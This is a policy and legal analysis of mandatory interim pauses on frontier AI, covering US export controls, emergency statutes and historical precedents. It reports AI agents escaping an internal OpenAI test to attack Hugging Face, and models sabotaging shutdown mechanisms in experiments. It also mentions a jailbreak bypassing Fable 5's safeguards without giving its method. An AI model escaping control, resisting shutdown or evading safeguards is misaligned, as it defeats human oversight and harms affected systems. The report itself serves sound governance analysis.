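# Mandatory interim pauses on frontier AI before emergency legislation exists

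## What an interim pause on AI is and what the law must settle

An interim pause on artificial intelligence is a binding order or law that temporarily halts or restricts the training or operation of the most capable AI systems while lawmakers or a new regulator work out lasting rules. A pause on a whole class of activity, rather than on one company or system, is usually called a moratorium. Governments have imposed temporary halts on banks, offshore drilling and aircraft, often in a hurry and sometimes on doubtful legal authority, but the practice is new for AI.

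An interim pause would apply to frontier models, the most capable of their time. A statute needs a test that a court can apply, and legislators have mostly chosen the amount of computation used in training. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier-AI frameworks by a Washington think tank, found that US bills often pair a high computing threshold with a second one for computing cost or company revenue. A common computing threshold is 10^26 operations over the whole training run. The European Union sets its threshold lower and lets officials designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. All of these tests are proxies, and a pause that relies on computation alone will miss a model that was trained with less computation but is just as dangerous.

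Developers train a model by running huge quantities of data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Deploying a model means letting people or other software use it. Many leading developers deploy through hosted access, where customers reach the model over the internet and the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off everyone's access. A developer cannot do this with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, because it cannot recall the copies even if ordered to.

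### What a pause could halt

A pause on training stops developers from creating new models but leaves existing ones in use. It addresses fears about what the next model will be able to do. Enforcement is easier because few companies can afford a frontier training run, but training happens out of public view, and officials may learn of a run only if the developer or its cloud provider discloses it.

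A pause on public access, by contrast, cuts customers off at once but lets the developer keep the weights and continue testing the model internally. Internal testing carries its own risks, as an incident in the summer of 2026 showed.

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped an internal OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible, that it had reduced their safeguards for the test, and that Hugging Face's own team had detected and stopped the activity there. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another, that 700 of them joined the attack, and that OpenAI did not know of the breach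 until a week after it happened. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a ban on public release would not have covered it. Members of Congress soon cited the breach to argue for new stopping powers. But the best-known bill was already in draft, with a text dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

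Lawmakers can also pause only a particular use, such as cybersecurity work or companion chatbots. This is the least disruptive option, but it depends on developers telling one use from another with filters that determined users try to get around. Halting data-center construction is the slowest option. It does not affect existing models, and it constrains developers only when they run short of computing power, perhaps years later. Its appeal is largely legal, since local governments already decide what people may build and where.

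### Three legal routes

Officials who want to stop an AI system immediately have to use an existing law that covers it. The US government did so on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, opens with this episode because no law written for AI was involved. An older law has the advantage of being available, but its terms were written for another problem. An official who uses export controls, for example, must present a safety concern as a question about which users are foreign.

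Congress can instead enact the pause itself, specifying in the statute which activity is paused and for how long. No agency then has to find that anything dangerous has happened, because Congress has made that judgment by voting. The drawbacks are that the pause has to wait for the vote and is hard to change afterward. Narrowing it or ending it early requires another vote, unless the statute already includes a clause that allows such changes.

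Under a standing emergency power, Congress defines the trigger in advance and an official acts when it occurs. Two House members introduced a bill that follows this model, the AI Kill Switch Act, on July 23, 2026, but Congress has not enacted it. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to Ted Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

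The routes differ most in when officials can use them. If a crisis comes before Congress has legislated, officials have only borrowed authority on the first day. A statutory pause can follow as soon as both chambers and the president agree on one. A standing power helps only if the government enacted it before the crisis.

A government can also persuade a company to delay a release. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 at the government's request, and Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements. Because a company can refuse such a request, this kind of delay is not an interim pause, even if it looks similar to customers.

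### The questions a pause must answer

Anyone who drafts a pause has to decide who may order it, what event and what evidence justify it, how much activity it covers, how long it lasts, who reviews it, and what must happen before the activity resumes. Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" obscures most of these decisions by making a stop sound like an engineering matter. He divides stopping into four dimensions. *Technical affordances* are the physical and digital means of interrupting the system, and the collateral damage each may do. *Interruption authority* is the legal or institutional power to order the stop, including the procedure for contesting it. *Epistemic triggers* are the signals or evidence sufficient to justify the stop. *Epistemic standing* concerns whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or disputing it.

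All four are easy on an escalator. It has a red button that anyone may press, and the hazard is easy to see and takes no training to recognize. Even so, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes in February 2026 before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. A chemical plant is harder to stop because an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or leak that the operators fear, so trained staff have to shut it down in a set order.

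Agentic AI is harder again. Perez identifies six sites at which someone could interrupt a running agent:

- the model itself
- the interfaces through which the agent uses tools and services
- the server that runs the agent's program
- the servers that run the model
- the processors underneath
- the power supply

A halt at any single point is partial. If the developer stops the model, instructions the model has already issued may still take effect. If a cloud operator shuts down the program's server, the program can start again elsewhere. No halt takes back a payment or message the agent has already sent.

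The system may also resist being shut down. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task, though he grants that the scenarios were stylized and that nobody knows how common such behavior is in ordinary use. In a benchmark of realistic, benign situations, the rate was about 16 percent. He concludes that, whatever the rate, the control must be somewhere the model cannot alter it. A model's output becomes an action only when conventional software executes it, so a person can stop the action by revoking the software's credentials or cutting its connection, regardless of what the model writes.

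Authority is divided among the same six sites. The developer typically controls the model, a customer controls the tools, and a cloud company or utility controls the machines and the electricity. None of them can stop the whole system, and no public body has the authority to make them act together. In the July breach, Hugging Face could defend its own servers but had no control over OpenAI's agents. OpenAI could have shut the agents down but did not know what they were doing.

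Triggers and standing are both hard to settle because the developer usually knows the most and has the most to lose from a halt. Under many existing rules, the regulated firm itself judges whether the danger has reached the threshold for action. Perez compares this with aviation, where an airline does not build its aircraft but has its own engineers and flight data, as well as the support of independent investigators. A hospital or bank cannot inspect the AI model it uses. It may notice a failure before the developer does, and it can stop using the model, but it has no say in whether the model keeps running for anyone else.

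Perez built this scheme for systems already in operation, and he treats proposals to slow AI development as a separate matter. The scheme therefore needs some adjustment to fit a pause on training or construction, where stopping is simpler and the length of the stop matters more. His proposal for emergency orders supplies much of what is missing. Each order would state its reasons and lapse after a short period set by statute, unless the agency renewed it by showing again that it was necessary. It would also set out the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that the company has met them. Those affected would get prompt review.

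An interim pause differs from an ordinary safety order in how it ends. A company under a safety order can fix the defect and ask to resume, but a company waiting for Congress to write rules can do nothing to end the pause sooner. If the pause lasts until the rules arrive, a deadlock in Congress turns it into a permanent ban that nobody voted for. If it has a sunset, a date on which it lapses, the same deadlock lets the activity resume without any rules. Letting companies resume once they meet an interim standard would ease this problem, but someone would have to write that standard quickly, and lack of time was the reason for the pause.

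### How little existing AI law provides

Perez examined forty instruments of AI governance in force or on offer by the autumn of 2026, covering national laws, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Seven contain binding requirements to stop something: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean framework laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the requirements in the EU act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law apply to a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or to permission to use it. California's law, for instance, requires a provider to revoke a customer's license within ninety-six hours if the customer has modified the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

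None of the forty gives a complete account of how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when operation may resume. No instrument in force covers a deployment's servers, processors or power supply. At best, an official therefore has authority over the developer, but not over the companies whose machines run the deployment.

Perez's count leaves out laws that govern older activities AI has entered, such as vehicle codes, and he does not claim to have covered every jurisdiction. It also excludes general-purpose statutes such as export controls, and one of those statutes led to the June withdrawal. Seven of forty is a fair measure of how rarely lawmakers writing about AI have provided for stopping it, but a determined government could find more powers than the count includes.

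No federal statute in the United States creates a dedicated power to halt an AI system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but do not give the offices that receive the reports power to interrupt the model. California's legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

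President Donald Trump's main statement on the subject is Executive Order 14,409, which he signed on June 2, 2026, and which was published on June 5. The order directs officials to design a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models." Participating developers would let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it. A draft had allowed up to 90 days, and industry representatives objected that this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models are covered, with the help of classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, identified three weaknesses of such a scheme: major developers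 may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the danger.

The order also contains a disclaimer, which applies only to the voluntary framework. Under section 3(c) of the Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Commentators often cite this as proof that the administration had renounced compulsory control, but section 5(a) preserves the agencies' existing legal authority, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department turned to export controls.

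## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, and other existing US powers

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026, and both were offline three days later. They are the same underlying model. Fable was generally available and used classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend computer systems.

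### From the letter to the return of the models

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Senior officials then held about a day of tense calls with Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

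Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The company now needed a license to give any "foreign person," anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a license, but he gave no reason for the restriction and no end date beyond "until further notice," according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

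American customers could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people register for a cloud service with an email address, without being asked their nationality, and can disguise their location with cheap software. Knowing customers' locations would not have been enough anyway, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those among Anthropic's own engineers in San Francisco. By midnight the company had disabled both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

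Commerce restored access in stages. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to the organizations listed in an annex to his letter and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Approving whole organizations avoided the need to check each user's nationality, but it also meant that officials were now choosing who could use the model. The government lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, and Anthropic restored it worldwide on July 1.

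The government published no conditions for the return, so the best evidence of them is what Anthropic did and promised. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the technique Amazon reported in more than 99 percent of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless coding requests. The company also made four commitments:

- to give designated officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release
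- to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- to work toward a shared, voluntary standard for the industry

Some of this continued existing practice, but a defect in one model had also led to commitments about future models. In his letter of June 26, Lutnick recorded a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases," a phrase he did not explain.

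### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and now co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the government's side in a June 13 post on X, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks wrote that the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction as soon as Anthropic had patched the flaw. He disputed the company's description of the flaw as minor, arguing that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. He added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for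 Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. It says officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic conceded that someone probably would eventually, since no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that recalling every model with a flaw of this size would stop new releases across the industry.

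Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could reproduce Fable's one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who reviewed the Amazon findings, concluded that the export controls harmed US cybersecurity, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank.

The two sides also disagree about the hours before the letter. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the administration had pleaded with the company for hours to cooperate and turned to export controls only as "a last resort." According to CEPA, Anthropic says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details and never genuinely sought its cooperation. The two sides clearly talked, but they dispute how much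 evidence Anthropic had when it declined to pull the model.

The published evidence about what Amazon's demonstration revealed favors Anthropic, but most of it comes from Anthropic, and Moussouris saw the research because the company shared it with her. Testing one demonstration also doesn't establish how much further the same method could go, and the government did not release an evaluation that would answer this. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that makes such assessments. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers judged even the original safeguards to be extraordinarily strong.

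Officials may have had other reasons. Semafor, citing one unnamed source, reported that some in the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in the talks about the bypass. Repairing Fable's classifiers would not have addressed that concern, which suggests that the bypass mattered more. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being labeled a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). None of this proves retaliation, but outsiders could not rule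 it out because the government issued no written finding.

### The legal basis for the order

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. Kessler's agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Lutnick used a procedure in those rules called an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new regulation.

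Commerce had already used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often ahead of broader public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, names Nvidia as a recent recipient. The letter to Anthropic differed mainly in that it covered every foreign national in the world.

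Lutnick cited two provisions, and neither fits the order well. The regulation at 15 C.F.R. 744.22 concerns exports that would serve the military intelligence services of a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice odd, because the order applied equally to people from everywhere else and Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked him for the factual basis for finding such uses, in a letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

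The statutory provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is closer to what the government was trying to do. It allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A model released three days earlier is clearly emerging technology, but using the provision raises a procedural problem. The four House members read another part of section 4817 as requiring interagency consultation and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging, and they asked whether the department had done either.

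Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. His reason was that, unlike license applications, "is informed" letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may be right about the letters in general, but it does not settle whether section 4817 has its own requirement.

The lawmakers also asked what would lead Commerce to rescind the order, how long that decision would take, and who would make it. An interim pause ordinarily specifies these terms. The June 12 letter specified none of them, though it included a procedure for requesting a license. The clearest guidance Anthropic had on how to end the halt was a social media post by Sacks, an outside adviser.

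### Is using a hosted model an export?

Even if the cited provisions apply, Commerce can require a license only for an export or a similar transfer. Sending model weights to a server in another country would plainly qualify. Anthropic's customers had only hosted access, so they received the models' answers but not the weights.

For people inside the United States, the government has to rely on the deemed export rule. Under 15 C.F.R. 734.13(b), releasing controlled "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights probably receives such a release. It is much less clear whether an ordinary user does. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that merely being able to access it is not one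 either, because neither reveals the underlying technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Harvard Law Review concludes that calling a chat with Fable a release of its technology would be "a considerable stretch."

The government would probably point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If a competitor can copy the model's abilities this way, giving it access looks like a slow transfer of the technology. Anthropic is badly placed to dismiss this argument because it has often warned that Chinese laboratories use distillation to extract its models' capabilities.

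Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that it can run. A skilled engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source code from the object code. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, so the possibility of laborious reconstruction has not been enough in the past to bring something under the rule. The analogy is good, but it is weaker for distillation, which copies what a model can do without recovering how it was built. If a model can find software vulnerabilities, the government is worried about that ability.

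Rozenshtein also considers a different theory, in which the controlled item is the model's output. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some cyberattack tools are controlled items. An answer that helps a foreign user build one could therefore be an export, and nobody would dispute that the user had received it. But this theory covers only dangerous answers, while Lutnick's order covered the whole model. To justify an order that broad, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which is the fact in dispute.

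Recent history also counts against the government. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule would have put the weights of advanced models on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that the House thought existing law did not cover such use. A court would give that inference only limited weight, since legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

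An order like this would be ineffective against an open-weight model, and the regulations exempt software that its owner has made widely available to the public. Export law would also do little to stop training. It could keep foreign researchers off a project, but an American company could continue with American staff and data centers.

### Judicial review and the Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Courts have little room to review such orders. The Export Control Reform Act exempts actions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge an agency's decision as unreasoned or procedurally improper. A challenger can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that the agency acted entirely outside its statutory power. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington allowed the second kind of claim under an earlier export statute,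 even though that statute made the department's decisions final. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited such claims to cases where an agency defies a specific prohibition in a statute, and compared them to a Hail Mary pass. A judge who doubts that hosted access is a release could therefore still decline to intervene.

A company could instead ignore the letter and raise its objections when the government tried to punish it. That would be risky, because a willful violation of the export statute carries up to 20 years in prison.

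Anthropic complied and negotiated. The first legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for litigators and employs developers in Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, asked the judge to vacate the order, and indicated that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026), arguing that a company in such a fast-moving field cannot recover lost time.

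Legion mainly argued that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest," which is the type of claim that the export statute leaves open. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion argued in particular that no export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency power of great economic or political importance.

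No court ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its law firm confirmed on July 31 in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The restrictions on Fable had lasted 18 days, and Legion had sued on the eleventh day. An order that brief can easily end before a judge considers it, so the government keeps a power whose legality is untested.

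### Emergency statutes a president could try

Export controls led Anthropic to cut off American users only because it could not separate them from foreign ones. A developer that verified its customers' identities could have kept serving Americans. To halt a model for everyone, or to stop a training run, a president would need a law that covers domestic activity, and the laws usually suggested for this all predate the technology.

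Bullock et al. (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, ranked such laws by their likely usefulness. It put the Defense Production Act, export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) among the most promising, with the Communications Act further down. A Lawfare analysis of whether a president could require vetting of new models dismissed both IEEPA and the Communications Act, leaving only the Defense Production Act as a serious possibility. Much of the difference arises because the memorandum covered oversight, which includes collecting information and monitoring foreign customers. These statutes support those activities much better than they support a ban.

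**The National Emergencies Act and IEEPA.** The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out how a president declares an emergency and requires the president to name the other statutes whose powers the declaration will activate. The Act does not itself allow a president to halt anything. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, which the president may veto.

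Presidents invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) more often than any other emergency statute. If an unusual and extraordinary threat comes wholly or largely from abroad, the act lets the president block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Most US economic sanctions are based on it, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. IEEPA therefore applies to hosted access more naturally than the export regulations do, if the customer is foreign.

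It is poorly suited to a domestic pause. When a US company trains a model on its own servers or sells access to Americans, there may be no foreign property interest to regulate. Government lawyers could point to a foreign shareholder or a foreign-owned data center, but they would be using a minor foreign connection to control a domestic business. The threat must also come largely from abroad, which would exclude a model that had escaped its developer's control in California.

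Unlike the export statute, IEEPA has an exemption, the Berman Amendment (50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3)), that bars the president from using the act to restrict trade in information and informational materials such as books and films. Legion argued that Fable and its answers qualify, and Harvard Law Review finds the point arguable. The government's best response is that the Treasury applies the exemption to material that already exists, whereas a model composes each answer on request. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs*). A president who used the act to shut down AI models would also have to show that Congress clearly authorized it.

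Congress passed the **Defense Production Act** in 1950 to direct industry toward military needs during the Korean War. For national defense, the president can use it to allocate materials, services and facilities, and to require companies to accept and prioritize contracts. It also allows the government to collect information from industry. President Joe Biden relied on the act in October 2023 to make developers of very large models disclose their training activities and safety test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023).

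The Defense Production Act has the domestic reach that IEEPA lacks, but its main powers are for getting things made. An official could try to use the allocation power to force a pause by assigning a developer's computing capacity to defense work, leaving none for the training run. That might delay one company for a while, but the order would be hard to defend if the government had no real use for the computers. The act also restricts the president's control over civilian markets unless the material is scarce and essential to defense, and most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. It would be more useful in a crisis for finding out quickly which companies are training what.

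**Section 706 of the Communications Act** of 1934, now at 47 U.S.C. 606, is the closest thing in federal law to an off switch. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or another national emergency, the president may close or take control of radio stations. The president may do the same to wire communications, which would include most of the internet's cables, only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war involving the United States.

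Lawyers for the government might argue that a data center serving a model is a facility for wire communication. But Congress was thinking of telephone and telegraph companies, and a court would probably notice that the order was aimed at the computing, not the communication. Even if the argument succeeded, closing the connection would stop hosted access, but the model could still run inside the building, and training could continue because it needs little contact with the outside world. Closing shared network facilities would also cut off hospitals, banks and other users. The order would also require a proclamation of a threat of war, which would be difficult to make honestly for a peacetime AI incident.

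### The GPT-5.6 delay and the case that licensing already exists

On June 26, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for the limited release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for users who had expected open access. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

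No export order applied to GPT-5.6. The request was based on voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the body that later became CAISI, and that Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026, according to Perez. OpenAI had also just seen a competitor lose its two best models in one evening.

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the result is effectively a licensing system. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, all without authorization from Congress. Conner sees a stark contradiction with the licensing disclaimer in the June 2 executive order. He is particularly worried about favoritism, arguing that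 a president could now secretly approve one political party as a "trusted partner" with early access before an election and exclude the other.

Some on the right reached the same conclusion. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the supposedly voluntary testing program as a de facto preapproval regime and noted that the paper's author had predicted this when Trump signed the order.

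The administration rejects the description. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the administration does not approve private companies' releases, although two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials were deciding which organizations could use the newest models. The White House had earlier written on social media that it was not overseeing all new models. The law firm Haug Partners quotes that post and doubts that the president could compel participation without new legislation. But when a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models."

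Conner is right about the practical effect, at least for companies that want good relations with Washington. But the system has a much weaker legal basis than a licensing requirement would. OpenAI could have declined the request it received, and Kessler's threat depends on an interpretation of "export" that a court might reject. A developer would lose weeks of sales while testing that interpretation in court, however, and Anthropic had strong reasons to settle because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

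The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August without publishing it. Two months later, in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) still asked which models the framework covers, who has access to its text, and whether a company that joins may share a model with foreign governments. He wants Congress to give the government a temporary power to pause frontier AI, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the president.

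## Pauses imposed before Congress acted: banks in 1933, steel in 1952, evictions in 2020 and 2021

Conner's proposal would have Congress legislate before the next halt. In past emergencies, presidents and agencies have sometimes taken control of private business before Congress acted. Congress approved the 1933 bank closures within three days, but it did not authorize the 1952 steel seizure or the 2021 eviction ban, and the Supreme Court struck both down.

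### The bank holiday of 1933

By early 1933 thousands of American banks had failed, and frightened depositors were withdrawing cash and gold. George Harrison, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wanted President Herbert Hoover to close every bank in the country. He argued that a closure would calm people and "allow time for the enactment of remedial legislation," according to Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933*, a history published by the Federal Reserve. Hoover refused. By March 4, when Franklin Roosevelt took office, banks in thirty-seven states were closed or limiting withdrawals under state orders.

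*Proclamation 2039* (Roosevelt, 1933), issued at one in the morning on March 6, suspended all banking transactions through March 9, the day Congress was due to meet in special session. The Treasury secretary could allow exceptions. Roosevelt cited section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 as his legal authority. That section let the president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" dealings in foreign exchange and the export or hoarding of gold, silver and currency.

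The statute was a poor fit for a peacetime bank closure. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Emergency Powers* (1996) says it seemed intended only for wartime. The passage Roosevelt quoted also did not mention deposits, loans or other ordinary banking. He presented the closure as a way to prevent hoarding, which explains a ban on withdrawals much better than a ban on lending.

Congress met on March 9 and that evening passed *An Act To provide relief in the existing national emergency in banking* (1933), usually called the Emergency Banking Act. Treasury staff had prepared the bill while Hoover was still president, and many members voted without a chance to read it, according to Greene's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*. Section 2 amended the 1917 statute by extending section 5(b) to any national emergency that the president declared and adding payments by banks to the list of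 things the president could control. Section 1 provided that everything the president and the Treasury secretary had done under section 5(b) since March 4 was "hereby approved and confirmed."

Section 4 of the act also allowed banks in the Federal Reserve System to do business during the emergency, but only as the Treasury permitted. Roosevelt extended the closure that day in *Proclamation 2040* (1933), and on March 10 he authorized the Treasury to let member banks resume business. His March 10 order cited both the new act and the old one (reproduced in Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, *Banking Holiday of 1933*, 1933).

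Officials let solvent banks open first, required weaker ones to reorganize, and kept hopelessly insolvent ones shut. The regional Federal Reserve Banks recommended banks for reopening, and the Treasury licensed those it approved. Banks in the twelve Federal Reserve cities opened on March 13, those in about 250 other cities on March 14, and sound banks elsewhere on March 15. By then, Jabaily reports, banks holding 90 percent of the country's banking resources were operating again. About 4,000 banks never reopened.

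By the end of March, people had redeposited about two-thirds of the extra cash they had accumulated in the four weeks before the closure. The redeposits cannot be attributed to the closure alone, because the government had also strengthened the banks while they were shut. The Federal Reserve could now issue emergency currency against a bank's sound assets, and Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover any losses the Reserve Banks suffered on emergency loans.

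### What ratification does in law

When Congress ratifies an executive act, courts treat the act as though Congress had authorized it from the start, provided that Congress could have done so. A bank that sued on March 7 could have argued that the 1917 statute did not apply in peacetime, but by March 10 that argument would have failed. During the Civil War, Lincoln suspended habeas corpus (a prisoner's right to have a judge review the detention) on his own authority, and Congress likewise ratified the suspension in 1863.

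Congress cannot ratify an action that the Constitution forbids Congress itself to take. It also probably could not pass a later statute to punish a company for defying an order that was invalid at the time, because the Constitution bars retroactive criminal laws. That might reassure an AI developer, but the developer would have to guess whether a court would find the order invalid.

The 1933 ratification clause approved actions taken "pursuant to the authority conferred by" section 5(b), so a challenger could have argued that, read literally, it did not cover a closure that went beyond that section. The Congressional Research Service reads the clause as covering all of Roosevelt's actions, which was plainly what Congress wanted. When ratifying an AI pause, Congress could avoid this argument by naming the order and stating which activities it covers.

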